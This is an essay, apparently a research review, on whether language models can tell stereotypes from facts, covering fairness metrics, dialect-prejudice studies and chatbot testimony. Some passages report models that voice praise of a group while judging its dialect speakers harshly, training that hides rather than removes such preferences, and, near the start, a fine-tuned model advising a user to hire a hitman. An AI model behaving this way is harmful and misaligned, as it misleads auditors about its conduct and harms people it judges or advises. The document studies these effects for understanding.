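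He adds that nobody can see what such training changes inside the model. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write malicious computer code, and the models then gave dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. One suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. This is good evidence that the effects of further training are hard to predict, but weaker evidence that they are superficial, because training on a narrow task affected answers well beyond it.

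### Whether the model could sort them

Step 2 casts doubt on step 4. If a model captures much of what goes on in writers' heads, it should also capture their sense of what is a contradiction and what is an insult. Counts of neighbouring words do not distinguish the three statements, but whole sentences can. For example, writers mention male nurses as a matter of course and complain about party guests who make assumptions. A system that learned only distributional information about word pairs would miss this, but Resnik himself says that language models learn far more.

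He accepts that a model can describe the differences between such statements when asked. He denies that we can infer from this how the model represents them, because assistant models can speak well of a group when asked about it directly and still show prejudice against its dialect. He admits he has no proof that pretrained models lack the distinction, but he thinks his argument puts the burden of evidence on those who say the models have it. He suggests that Bouyamourn's proof about factuality might be extended to bias, but until someone does that, step 4 is an empirical claim.

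Resnik also responds to critics who say that people are biased too. He replies that people have long experience of one another's prejudices and know roughly what to expect, but have little experience of a model's, and that developers can change a model's design. Other critics ask whether biased models do any harm. He concedes that he found surprisingly few systematic studies of real-world harm, because nearly all the research takes place under laboratory conditions. But he argues that evidence of possible harm is enough to delay a new drug, and that language models deserve similar caution.

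He also says that his conclusion could change if his assumptions stopped holding. One of them is that pretraining uses only text. Many models now train on images as well, but this may not help, since a large collection of photographs of nurses would show mostly women. Pictures of an unequal society give a model more evidence of the inequality, but they don't determine how the model should treat it.

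Resnik suggests building systems that separate a word's conventional meaning from what speakers convey with it in context. The conventional meaning of "nurse" includes nothing about gender. But this would separate only the first statement from the other two. The statements about the blue clothes and the dress would remain grouped together, because both are true at present and neither is part of the word's meaning. In Maryland Today's *To Make Better AI, Stop Tackling Problems ‘Whack-a-Mole’-Style, UMD Researcher Says*, an interview about the article, he also suggests giving factuality a privileged status. That would help with false associations, such as those between certain groups and laziness, but not with the statement about the dress, which is true.

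Only a norm distinguishes the blue clothes from the dress. Resnik seems to recognise this, because he also imagines systems that follow rules written by people, which forbid using a given category of information in inferences for a given purpose.

### Bias in word statistics

Resnik traces part of his case to an experiment on word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of system, in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017). Word embeddings give each word one fixed vector based on the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so they contain almost nothing but distributional information.

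They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words into categories as fast as they can. Most people are quicker when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. The researchers replaced speed with the similarity of vectors, measured by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way. The score of a word w is

s(w) = average cos(w, pleasant words) − average cos(w, unpleasant words)

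The effect size is the flowers' average score minus the insects' average score, divided by the standard deviation of all the scores, and it cannot exceed 2.

Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, a draft of the same study, reported these results for an embedding built from 840 billion words of web text:

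| Comparison | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Flowers more pleasant than insects | 1.50 |
| European American names more pleasant than African American names | 1.41 |
| Male names closer to career, female names to family | 1.81 |

The effect sizes are not comparable with those from tests on people, because the "subjects" are words. A similar score, for how close each of 50 occupations lies to female words, correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among American workers in that occupation. One method therefore recovered a harmless preference, a racial prejudice and an employment statistic, and nothing in the vectors marks which is which. The draft also gives an example from Google Translate in 2016. Turkish uses the same pronoun, "o", for "he" and "she", and the program translated "O bir doktor. O bir hemşire." as "He is a doctor. She is a nurse."

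The draft concludes that "bias is meaning". Bryson (2016) explained on her blog that if a word's meaning is no more or less than how people use it, then a system that learns meaning from text also learns the prejudices in that use. On this view, learning more meaning from text may bring more bias, which is almost the opposite of P4. Critics say that language models are biased because they do not grasp meaning, while Bryson and her colleagues think that a system would acquire prejudices by learning to understand language from text.

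Much again depends on how one defines "meaning". In a comment on *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines*, Narayanan's Princeton CITP post introducing the draft, the computer scientist Hal Daumé III wrote that gender is correlated with being a nurse but is not part of what "nurse" means. Bryson replied that a term's meaning is exactly the expectations people have for its use, though she conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far. Daumé is right about conventional meaning, since "male nurse" is not a contradiction. In Bryson's broader sense, the slogan is true almost by definition. In either sense, a system that learns from text learns the stereotype along with the meaning, and the experiment supports this.

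Resnik's remedy is to change how models represent words. Caliskan-Islam and her colleagues argue for leaving the associations in place and changing how the system acts on them, much as people can learn that a stereotype exists and that they should not apply it. An association between men and engineering does harm in a program that ranks applicants, but a historian using old job advertisements to infer who did the work needs it, so no single filter suits both tasks.

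That remedy needs a system that can take in an explicit rule and use it to override an association. A word embedding can't do this because it is only a list of vectors. An assistant model can at least take in a rule as an instruction, though it may not follow it in every case.

### Resnik's two formulas

Resnik also defines bias mathematically. Let a be an input, such as a job application, and o an output, such as an invitation to an interview. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another set Q, which is zero when the two are the same. If we leave out his symbol for the system's internal structure, his formula for bias in the neutral sense is

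B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

P(o) is the system's prior, the probabilities it assigns when it ignores the input, and P(o | a) is the probabilities it assigns given the input. A system that keeps its prior whatever the input, like the parrot that answers every question with "Almaty", has a divergence of zero and therefore infinite bias.

For harmful bias, he compares the outputs with and without the information that a norm forbids:

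B_h = 1 / D( P(o | r_f(a)) ‖ P(o | r_n(a)) )

Here r_f(a) is the input as the system represents it, and r_n(a) is the same representation without the forbidden information. Resnik describes harmful bias as the extent to which the outputs arise from using information that the system should not use. Suppose that a program would invite an applicant to an interview with probability 0.5 if it did not know the applicant's sex:

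| Chance of an interview when the program knows the sex | D | B_h as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | Infinite |
| 60% | 0.02 | About 50 |
| 90% | 0.37 | About 2.7 |

The printed formula gives infinite harmful bias to the program that ignores the applicant's sex and the lowest value to the one that relies on it most, which is the reverse of his description. Dividing by D is right in the first formula, because bias there means failing to respond to the input. But in the second formula bias means responding to part of the input, so the measure should be D itself. Both the preprint and the published article contain this inversion.

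Resnik's verbal argument uses neither formula, so the error does not weaken it. But anyone who used the printed formula to compare systems would rank them in reverse order. Without the inversion, the second formula matches the definition of harmful bias given at the start.

Even the corrected formula does not specify what r_n(a) should leave out. If a developer deletes the "sex" box from an application, the program may still infer the applicant's sex from a first name or membership of a women's chess club. If the developer deletes everything that correlates with sex, they must also delete a nursing diploma, which is a qualification. Whether a piece of information is fair to use depends partly on why it correlates with sex, which correlations do not show.

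### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proved in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that two situations can produce identical statistics even though they should be judged differently for fairness. For example, suppose a lender has two equally large groups of applicants, the Blues and the Greens, and A is 1 for a Blue and −1 for a Green.

In the first story, 88% of Blues and 12% of Greens would repay a loan. The lender also sees each applicant's financial record, a number that averages 1 for people who would repay and −1 for people who would not, with random variation around those averages. Among people who would repay, Blues and Greens have equally good records, and the same is true among those who would not. The most accurate score is

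R = record + A

and the probability of repayment is 1 / (1 + e^(−2R)). A Blue and a Green who both have a record of 0.5 get scores of 1.5 and −0.5, which correspond to repayment probabilities of 95% and 27%. The lender treats two people with the same record differently because of their group, which most people would call profiling.

In the second story, an applicant's wealth alone determines the chance of repayment, and Blues are richer on average. The most accurate score is simply

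R = wealth

Someone with a wealth of zero has a 50% chance of repaying. A Blue with a wealth of 1.5 has a 95% chance, and a Green with a wealth of −0.5 has a 27% chance. The lender never looks at anyone's group, so this does not seem directly discriminatory.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth so that a table of everyone's group, score and repayment has exactly the same statistics in both stories. An auditor who sees only the table must therefore give both lenders the same verdict.

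One such audit uses the criterion that Hardt and colleagues call equalized odds. It requires equal approval rates for Blues and Greens among people who would repay, and equal rates among people who would not. To satisfy it, the lender can subtract A from the score. If the lender approves everyone whose score is above zero, the approval rates in both stories are as follows:

| Applicants | Most accurate score | Adjusted score |
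|---|---|---|
| Blues who would repay | 98% | 84% |
| Greens who would repay | 50% | 84% |
| Blues who would default | 50% | 16% |
| Greens who would default | 2% | 16% |

The adjustment reduces the share of correct decisions from 92% to 84%. In the first story, the adjusted score is just the financial record, so the lender has stopped profiling. In the second, it is wealth minus A, so the lender now gives Greens a bonus for being Green, which Hardt and colleagues call a form of "corrective discrimination". Some people would defend that bonus and others would object to it, but we can't tell from the table whether the lender is giving one or has only stopped profiling.

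More data of the same kind would not help. Suppose the auditor obtains a table with three more columns, and the third always equals the sum of the other two. That column could be wealth, or it could be a combination of someone's record and group with no significance of its own. Hardt and colleagues write that the auditor learns nothing more from the columns "without attaching meaning to the features" or making causal assumptions. An experiment could help, because in the second story giving money to randomly chosen Greens would make them more likely to repay.

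This result corresponds exactly to Resnik's step 4. It proves that statistics alone sometimes cannot distinguish a fair use of information from an unfair one, even with unlimited data. Because Hardt and colleagues built the two stories to have the same statistics, the result leaves open whether statistics can make the distinction in other cases. They conclude that neither passing nor failing their test proves whether a system is fair.

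People who agree on all the statistics can also disagree about which rule is unbiased. Hardt and colleagues used American credit scores from 2003 to compare several lending rules, each with some claim to the word "unbiased". A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the greatest possible profit, but under it Black borrowers who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Requiring equal approval rates among people who would not default kept 92.8% of the profit, equalized odds kept 80.2%, and equal approval rates for all groups kept 69.8%.

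### Counterfactual fairness

If the causal story matters, a definition of fairness can include it. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. In symbols, for a person with features x and group a, and for every other group a′,

P( Ŷ(a) = y | x, a ) = P( Ŷ(a′) = y | x, a )

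Here Ŷ(a′) is the decision in a world where the person's group is a′, and everything that group membership affects has changed accordingly.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of a certain race also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. Suppose that a person's taste for red is their aggressiveness plus 1 if they belong to that race, and consider a member whose taste for red is 3. The calculation has three steps:

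1. Infer the hidden cause. Her aggressiveness must be 2.
2. Change her race and leave her aggressiveness alone.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on race. Her taste for red falls to 2.

An insurer that sets prices by taste for red alone would charge her for a 3 in the real world and for a 2 in the imagined one, so its prices are unfair even though it never asks about race. If it also recorded her race and subtracted the 1 that her race adds in the real world, it would charge her for a 2 in both. In this case the insurer has to use race to treat the races equally.

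This definition requires a world model in nearly LeCun's demanding sense, because someone has to know what would happen if one thing changed and others stayed fixed. P4 is therefore much more plausible for counterfactual fairness than for norms that only compare approval rates. But the designers can have this knowledge instead of the program. Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it is based only on things that group membership does not affect, and a very simple program can make such decisions if its designers choose the inputs correctly.

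Their other example shows how a bias can look like a fact. A city wants to predict crime by neighbourhood and uses arrest records. Segregated housing has concentrated people of one race in certain neighbourhoods, which the police patrol more heavily, so they make more arrests there. The sentence "This neighbourhood has more arrests" is true, but "People here commit more crimes" may be false. Writers who rely on the records will write both, and a model trained on their text will learn to associate them closely. A better understanding of how arrest records are produced would correct this bias, so this example supports P4.

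Knowing the causes does not always settle whether a decision is biased. Suppose that prejudiced employers turn away qualified members of some group, who then lose income and default on loans. A perfect prediction of who will default passes the test of equalized odds but fails the test of Kusner and colleagues, because group membership is among the causes of default. Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the tests give different results because they differ on whether a lender may act on the effects of an injustice that someone else committed. Kusner and colleagues mention variants that permit some causal paths from group to decision and forbid others, but people still have to choose which paths to permit.

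*Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) warns that ideas of fairness that conflict with the real causal relationships can mislead people and produce bad results. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that someone must first decide which imagined worlds to consider and what makes them close to the real one. If a woman had been born a man, she might have attended a different school, chosen a different career and never applied for the job. It is unclear how much of her life the comparison should change.

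### What text adds to the numbers

Hardt and colleagues' auditor sees a table of numbers, but a language model is trained on text that discusses causes and norms. Economists write about why some groups are poorer than others, courts explain why an employer may not use a certain test, and people describe how they lost a job. Even a column heading such as "wealth" gives the numbers below it a meaning. The two lenders would produce the same table, but people would write different things about them, so the proof does not apply to a system that can learn from those differences.

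Text also includes reports of experiments, which can reveal causes that a table of applicants doesn't show. In a study that Caliskan-Islam and her colleagues describe, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés and varied only the names. Applicants with typically European American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. The employers saw the same qualifications under different names, so the study comes close to the comparison that counterfactual fairness requires. A model can get evidence about the cause of a hiring gap from a description of this study, even though it has never changed anything in the world itself.

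A system has to process whole sentences to benefit from this. Harald Korneliussen commented under Narayanan's post that a text ranting about the association between men and programming would probably strengthen the association in a word embedding, because it puts the words next to each other. The sentence "Don't assume that the nurse is a woman" would likewise strengthen the association between "nurse" and "woman". A language model can do better, because the sentence changes which continuations are likely, and predicting them well requires treating it as an objection.

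Text is still an imperfect guide, because writers disagree about the causes of most differences between groups, and some of their explanations are prejudiced. If a false explanation dominates the training text, a model has little basis for rejecting it, just as it has little basis for rejecting an outdated map that everyone copies. People who learn about society mainly by reading are in a similar position, though they can sometimes check for themselves.

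Norms pose a different problem, because text can describe them but doesn't determine which ones a particular system should follow. A model can learn from text that many people object to guessing someone's job from a dress, that the law forbids certain uses of sex in hiring, and that norms differ between countries and decades. Even if a model accurately described every position in the debate over corrective discrimination, the lender would still have to choose one.

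So step 4 of Resnik's argument is too strong if it means that text contains no basis for telling the three statements about nurses apart. Text contains much evidence about which statements are matters of meaning, which are matters of fact, and which inferences people find unacceptable. Training rewards a model for using this evidence when it helps predict the next word, as it often does in an essay about prejudice. But when the model ranks job applications or picks a pronoun for a nurse, the statistical association may better predict what people have written, and the model may use that instead.

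## Whether language models can tell a stereotype from a fact

In step 4 of his argument, Resnik claims that a model's training gives it no way to distinguish associations that follow from a word's meaning, associations that are merely common, and associations that people object to using. This combines a descriptive claim with a normative one, and a model could distinguish the first two kinds of association without identifying which ones people object to using.

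### Wings and passengers

Most people agree that airplanes have wings and that airplanes have passengers. They also think that airplanes have wings because they are airplanes, but they hesitate to say the same about passengers. Psychologists call the first kind of property principled and the second statistical. Some have argued that nobody could learn the difference from associations between words, because the two kinds of sentence look the same.

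Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested this on language models. They wrote 208 statements about objects, animals and people, and 84 English speakers rated them from −3 (completely false) to 3 (completely true). "Airplanes have wings" averaged 2.9, and adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average to 2.6. The same addition lowered the average for the statement about passengers from 1.8 to 0.6.

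Principled properties also tend to be more common than statistical ones, so a system that tracked only how common each property is would seem to distinguish them. The raters therefore also judged how likely a member of each kind is to have the property, and the researchers controlled for these judgments. People's "because" ratings still separated principled from statistical properties almost as well as before.

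The researchers then tested six small models from 2018 and 2019, including BERT and GPT-2. They measured how similar each model's vector for a word such as "airplanes" was to its vector for the property. The similarity was greater for principled properties, but the difference largely disappeared once they controlled for how common the property was. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the same rating questions as the people. With that control, GPT-3.5's ratings barely distinguished the two kinds of property (t = 2.05, where about 2 is the usual threshold for statistical significance), while GPT-4's distinguished them clearly (t = 5.18).

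GPT-4's result is evidence that models can learn the distinction from text. It is weaker evidence that the ability comes with size, because the models were also tested by different methods. The study didn't measure GPT-4's vectors, and a crude comparison of vectors can miss a distinction that a model handles well when answering questions. GPT-4 had also had further training in answering questions. All eight models are old, so the study doesn't show how large the difference is in current ones.

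The test separates "nurses care for patients" from "nurses are women". But, like Resnik's appeal to conventional meaning, it does not separate the guess that a nurse wears blue clothes from the guess that a nurse wears a dress, so a model that passes it may still fail to distinguish unfair guesses from fair ones.

### Stereotypes about people who don't exist

A sentence such as "mosquitoes carry malaria" does not specify how many mosquitoes carry it. People accept the sentence even though fewer than 1% do. Psychologists have also found that people overestimate how common a property is when it is dangerous. This may be one way that people come to mistake a stereotype for a fact.

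In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) looked for the same tendency in models made by the French company Mistral. They put "all", "most", "some" or nothing in front of a sentence and calculated the model's loss, the same average as in training, on only the words that name the property. They took the option with the lowest loss as the best fit for the model. For "tigers have stripes", the method compares how easily the model predicts "stripes" after "all tigers have", "most tigers have", "some tigers have" and "tigers have".

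They applied this to 504 stereotypes, some about real groups and some about invented ones, such as "craguils are murderers". "All" was most often the best fit for negative stereotypes, and "most" for positive ones. There are no facts about craguils for a model to have learned, so the result for invented groups must come from the way people write about groups in general.

After further training, the model chose "all" less often and "some" more often for real groups, but it still often chose "all" for invented groups with bad reputations. The training may have taught the model to be careful about particular groups without teaching it that such generalisations are suspect whichever group they concern. However, the measure is indirect, because both bigots and critics quoting them write sentences like "all craguils are murderers", so a model can predict such a sentence without treating it as true.

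### Praise by name, prejudice by dialect

The normative distinction is harder to test because models have learned to give approved answers to questions about race. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, avoided the problem by never mentioning race. They gave 12 models tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and tweets in standard American English ("I am so happy ..."). They compared the probabilities each model gave to adjectives describing the speaker. In part of the study, the paired tweets had the same meaning, so any difference had to come from the dialect.

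When prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". It associated speakers of the dialect most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models also matched the dialect's speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used the dialect and 62.1% of the others. No real court works like this, so the figures are better evidence of the direction of the bias than of how much harm it would do.

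The researchers reported that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against any departure from standard English could adequately explain the results. They also compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which had further training on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named African Americans explicitly, but only from −1.15 to −1.03 for speakers of the dialect. The evidence supports the conclusion that the training changed the response to the group's name and barely changed the response to the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues make the stronger claim that it taught the models to conceal their racism.

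Researchers have since repeated the test on newer models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. When he rewrote a text in African American English, the share of "yes" answers on whether the writer was hireable fell for all 19 models, by about 30 percentage points on average. But when he changed only a person's name, all 19 models rated people with Arab and Black names as more hireable than people with white names, on average by about 8 points for Arab names and 3 points for Black names.

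Törnberg suggests that developers had corrected the bias that auditors most often look for. An auditor who varied only the names would conclude that these models favour minorities. Some of his other questions are weaker evidence of prejudice in the models themselves. The models' largest difference, 77 points, was on whether a text had a professional tone, and a model might answer "no" because it correctly predicts employers' prejudice against the dialect. The hiring question requires a judgement of the person, so a difference there is harder to excuse in this way.

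*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) extended the method to housing and Nigerian English, using ten models with public weights. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse adjectives than they did standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which educated Nigerians use in formal settings, did better than the American standard when the models assessed a tenant, but worse as the relationship became more personal, as with a roommate. The models were therefore responding to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' identity. A language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

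*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate pairs of tweets with the same intent, first separately and then together. The models showed more dialect bias when the tweets appeared together, although we might expect a model to be fairer when it can see that two people have said the same thing.

The training that was supposed to help may be part of the cause. Developers often train a reward model to imitate human raters, then use its scores to train the assistant. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often gave lower scores to text in African American English, and adds that filters remove much of the dialect from the training text. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven public reward models and found that they could reward harmful stereotypes, though the stereotypes varied by model. These results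 support Resnik's complaint that training on human ratings replaces one poorly understood set of biases with another.

### Recognition tests and stories

BBQ, a standard test of bias, describes situations in which a stereotype suggests an answer. In one, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Another version adds that the Christian confessed, which makes the Christian the right answer. A model has to ignore the stereotype in both cases, and a version of Claude Opus scores 99.7%.

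Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), in *StereoTales*, most of whom work for the AI testing company Giskard, report that figure and then describe a different kind of test. They asked 23 recent models for short stories in ten languages, about 650,000 in all. Each request fixed one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and a situation, such as going to a job interview. The model made up everything else. The researchers then looked for characteristics that occurred together unusually often, using the ratio

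lift = P(b | a) / P(b)

Suppose 5% of all main characters work in finance, but 12% of the Jewish ones do (the numbers are invented). The lift is 2.4, above the researchers' threshold of 2. They also required statistical significance.

In one study, 247 people in Britain rated which of the models' associations reinforce a harmful stereotype. An association counted as harmful only if the median rater agreed. Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations, along with around 200 harmless ones. Twelve of the 23 models gave Jewish characters financial jobs unusually often, and all 23 put non-binary characters in the arts. More capable models produced, if anything, slightly more harmful associations.

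A model can score well on BBQ and still write a biased collection of stories. BBQ tests whether the model draws unsupported conclusions about people, while the stories show which characters it chooses when no conclusion is needed. A single story about a Jewish banker makes no claim about the world and is neither false nor unfair. The bias appears only when someone counts thousands of stories, and a model that writes them one at a time has no record of the others.

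The models could often identify the harmful associations when the researchers asked about them. Their ratings of harm correlated with people's at 0.62. They rated stereotypes about gender as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful. Researchers have concentrated on gender for years, so the models may have partly learned which topics are sensitive.

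Forbidding stereotypes in the prompt helped, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters had about the same effect as giving no instruction. The first result is some evidence that a model can apply a norm when prompted that it doesn't apply by default. But forbidding stereotypes tended to reduce associations in general, including harmless ones, so the model may have been varying its characters more rather than picking out the unfair associations.

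The harmful associations also depended on the language of the request. For a given model, about half of them appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as less educated. This variation fits Version 3 of the argument, in which a model represents what particular communities write, because associations based on facts about groups should not change with the language of the request. The associations need not all be prejudices, though, since a story in Italian is likely to be set in Italy, where the facts about immigrants are different.

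### What errors in the text do

Critics who accept P4 would expect a model to rely more on stereotypes when it understands less. Marcuzzi, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias*, tested something close to this by adding the kinds of mistakes that learners of English make. One of their tests uses sentences such as "The carpenter stopped the housekeeper and helped him." The carpenter is the one helping, so "him" must be the housekeeper, although most people think of housekeepers as women. Another version of each sentence uses the other pronoun, so that the right answer fits the stereotype.

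Mistral's model got the original sentence right ten times out of ten. After the researchers added errors, it chose the carpenter eight times out of ten, and in one of these answers it explained that housekeepers are typically female. It still got the twin with "her" right every time, although that sentence contained the same errors.

The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for five models when errors affected about 30% of the words the researchers allowed to change.

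| Kind of error | Right answer fits the stereotype | Right answer contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
| Articles and similar words | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| Spelling | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Verbs | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Prepositions | 4.1 | 12.4 |
| All four kinds mixed | 4.8 | 9.8 |

The last row could mean that the model tends to choose the stereotyped answer when errors make a sentence unreadable. Suppose the errors make a fraction u of the sentences unreadable, the model would otherwise have got these right, and it now chooses the stereotyped answer with probability s. The loss is then u(1 − s) when the stereotype is right and us when it is wrong. These equal 4.8 and 9.8 points if u is 14.6%, or about one sentence in seven, and s is 0.67, or about two times in three. Random guessing would make the two losses equal.

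Marcuzzi and colleagues also tested whether errors hurt the models as much when no stereotype suggests a wrong answer. The models lost at most 4.6 points on general knowledge questions and on BBQ questions whose text states the answer. This supports their explanation, but those questions may also be easier to understand despite the errors than a sentence that depends on a single pronoun.

Their best evidence that comprehension matters comes from training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B further, one on clean puzzles and the other on the same puzzles with errors added. They left out every puzzle that contained an explicit gender word or one of the occupations in the test. Errors in the test sentences then widened the gap between sentences that fit the stereotype and sentences that contradict it by 6.5 points in the copy trained on clean puzzles and 3.0 points in the other. Training on faulty English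 therefore reduced the model's reliance on stereotypes, even though the puzzles had nothing to do with them. On BBQ, errors did not increase the bias of the copy trained on faulty puzzles, but that copy was more biased on clean text than the one trained on clean puzzles.

The study has limits that matter for actual learners. A program inserted the errors, learners typically make mistakes in 10–20% of their words rather than 30%, and the results for race and religion were weaker and less consistent than those for gender.

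Comprehension limits bias in the carpenter's case because the sentence settles who "him" is, and a model that can follow the sentence doesn't need the stereotype. This explanation is less complete for the researchers' other use of BBQ, in which they removed the option "unknown" and asked about texts that don't settle the question, so understanding the text couldn't reveal the right answer. The score for preferring stereotyped answers still rose from an average of about 12 on clean text to about 18 at the highest error rate, out of a possible 100.

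By contrast, the dialect study by Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models were better at processing African American English but had stronger hidden prejudice against its speakers. A reader has to recognise a dialect before holding it against anyone, and better comprehension may make that recognition easier. The evidence therefore supports P4 for questions that the text answers. For judgements that the text leaves open, such as whether a stranger would be a good tenant, a model that understands the text better may be more prejudiced as a result.

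### When treating people alike is the mistake

Angelina Wang and colleagues argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) that it is often wrong to try to solve this problem by making a model ignore group membership. For example, the American military draft applies only to men, so a model that gives the same answer about it for men and women is wrong about the law. They separate tests about facts from tests about values, and report that existing methods of reducing bias can make models worse at recognising when a difference matters.

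Jessica Hullman's 2024 blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* explains why such damage is hard to avoid. She discusses an experiment by Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues in which models sorted words like "home" and "salary" under the names Julia and Ben. The models tended to put words about home under Julia and words about the office under Ben, and these assignments predicted which of the two they would choose to lead a management workshop. A developer may want to remove that association but keep the probably accurate one between women and yoga, as well as the historical fact that more men than women worked outside the home. Further training changes how the model responds to the kinds of prompt it covers, but doesn't guarantee how the model will respond to other kinds.

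The results on names and dialects fit her account. A model that had learned why it is unfair to judge an applicant by race should not treat a Black name as an advantage and a Black dialect as a disadvantage. A simpler explanation is that the model learned a separate response to each cue. A test made up only of cases where groups should be treated alike cannot show whether a model can tell a stereotype from a fact, because a model that always ignored groups would pass.

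### Evidence beyond what a model says when asked

Resnik does not accept a model's answers about stereotypes as evidence of how it represents them. His objection applies to GPT-4's success with the airplanes, because the researchers got that result by asking the model. The dialect studies justify his caution, since they found models whose answers about a group differed sharply from their judgements of its members. They don't prove his claim that models lack the distinction between a stereotype and a fact, because a model may represent the distinction without using it.

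Testing whether a model can tell a stereotype from a fact requires examining its internals. Abdullah and Orji describe a study by Himelstein and colleagues (2026) that used activation steering, which intervenes on a model's internal activations, on ten models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The study found that strong preferences between demographic groups were already separable in the internal vectors before the model produced any output. Further training suppressed the expression of these preferences but did not remove them.

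This supports Resnik's doubts about later training, but it also shows that the preferences leave traces in the model that a developer can find and change. It does not yet answer his question, because a direction that represents a preference for one group over another is different from one that represents whether using the group is fair. Erasing group membership completely would prevent the model from ranking applicants by sex, but also from identifying who is subject to the draft.

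An adequate test would start with a pretrained model, because human raters have not yet taught it which topics are sensitive. Researchers would collect equally common associations, as Hu and colleagues did, and ask people which ones would be unfair to use for a stated purpose. The associations would have to be worded equally politely, as in the examples of the blue clothes and the dress, so that a probe could not succeed by detecting insults. The probe would have to identify the unfair associations for groups absent from its training data, including invented groups.

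The last step would be to change the vectors so that the probe read "unfair" instead of "fair". The model should then stop using the association when it ranks applicants, even if nobody has mentioned fairness, but its answers to factual questions about the same group should not change. This result would refute step 4 for the norms tested. If the probe could separate wings from passengers but not the blue clothes from the dress, Resnik would be right about the part of the distinction that matters most for bias.

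## Whether the system itself must understand

Suppose a language model fails every test described so far, so that it has no world model, grasps no meanings, and cannot tell a stereotype from a fact. Even then, the critics' conclusion follows only if truth and fairness require understanding, as P3 and P4 claim. Two simple devices suggest that truth and fairness don't require it.

A thermometer understands nothing about heat, but it gives true readings because the liquid inside it expands as the air gets warmer. It does better than the parrot that went on saying "Almaty", because its output changes when the facts change.

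A lottery for places at a popular school gives every child the same chance, so the result can't depend on a child's sex or race, and the lottery is free of harmful bias.

The lottery is fair because it ignores everything about the children, which makes it useless for tasks where some differences matter. A hospital that allocated kidneys by lottery would pass over patients who were about to die. A lottery can also go wrong, as one did in December 1969, when the United States drew birth dates to decide the order in which it would draft young men. Officials had badly mixed the capsules that held the dates, so dates late in the year tended to come out early, and men born in December were more likely to be drafted. Statisticians detected the fault from the results. A device can therefore be fair without understanding anything, but people may need to understand a lot to build it and to notice when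 it fails.

### Instruments and testimony

Philosophers distinguish beliefs based on instruments, such as clocks and thermometers, from beliefs based on testimony, which is another person's word. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) explains why chatbots are hard to classify. They are machines too, but someone who asks ChatGPT who the 39th American president was and reads "It's Jimmy Carter" seems to learn this in much the same way as someone who asks a friend.

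Iizuka starts from two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Sosa set for relying on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and the user must have a good reason to assume it is, such as a run of good results or a recommendation. Neither condition requires the instrument to understand anything. The user doesn't have to understand much either. For example, a driver can learn from a fuel gauge that the tank is half full without knowing how the gauge works.

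Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller object that no instrument is perfectly accurate, so nobody who sees a clock showing 1:55:06 could justifiably believe that it is 1:55:06. Iizuka replies that people normally conclude only that it is about 1:55. A wordless instrument outputs only the position of a pointer, which a person must interpret. A thermometer's readings are therefore true only within some margin and under an agreed way of reading the scale.

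Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that neither theories about gauges and clocks nor theories of testimony fit a chatbot's output. Theories about gauges and clocks deal with the reliability of signals and ignore what a sentence claims, but a chatbot produces complete sentences. Most theories of testimony assume that a testifier intends to tell someone something, is responsible for its truth, and can be trusted as a person. On similar grounds, the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker calls automated announcements at railway stations fake testimony. Freiman proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs", but Iizuka points out that nobody has yet worked out when such beliefs would be justified.

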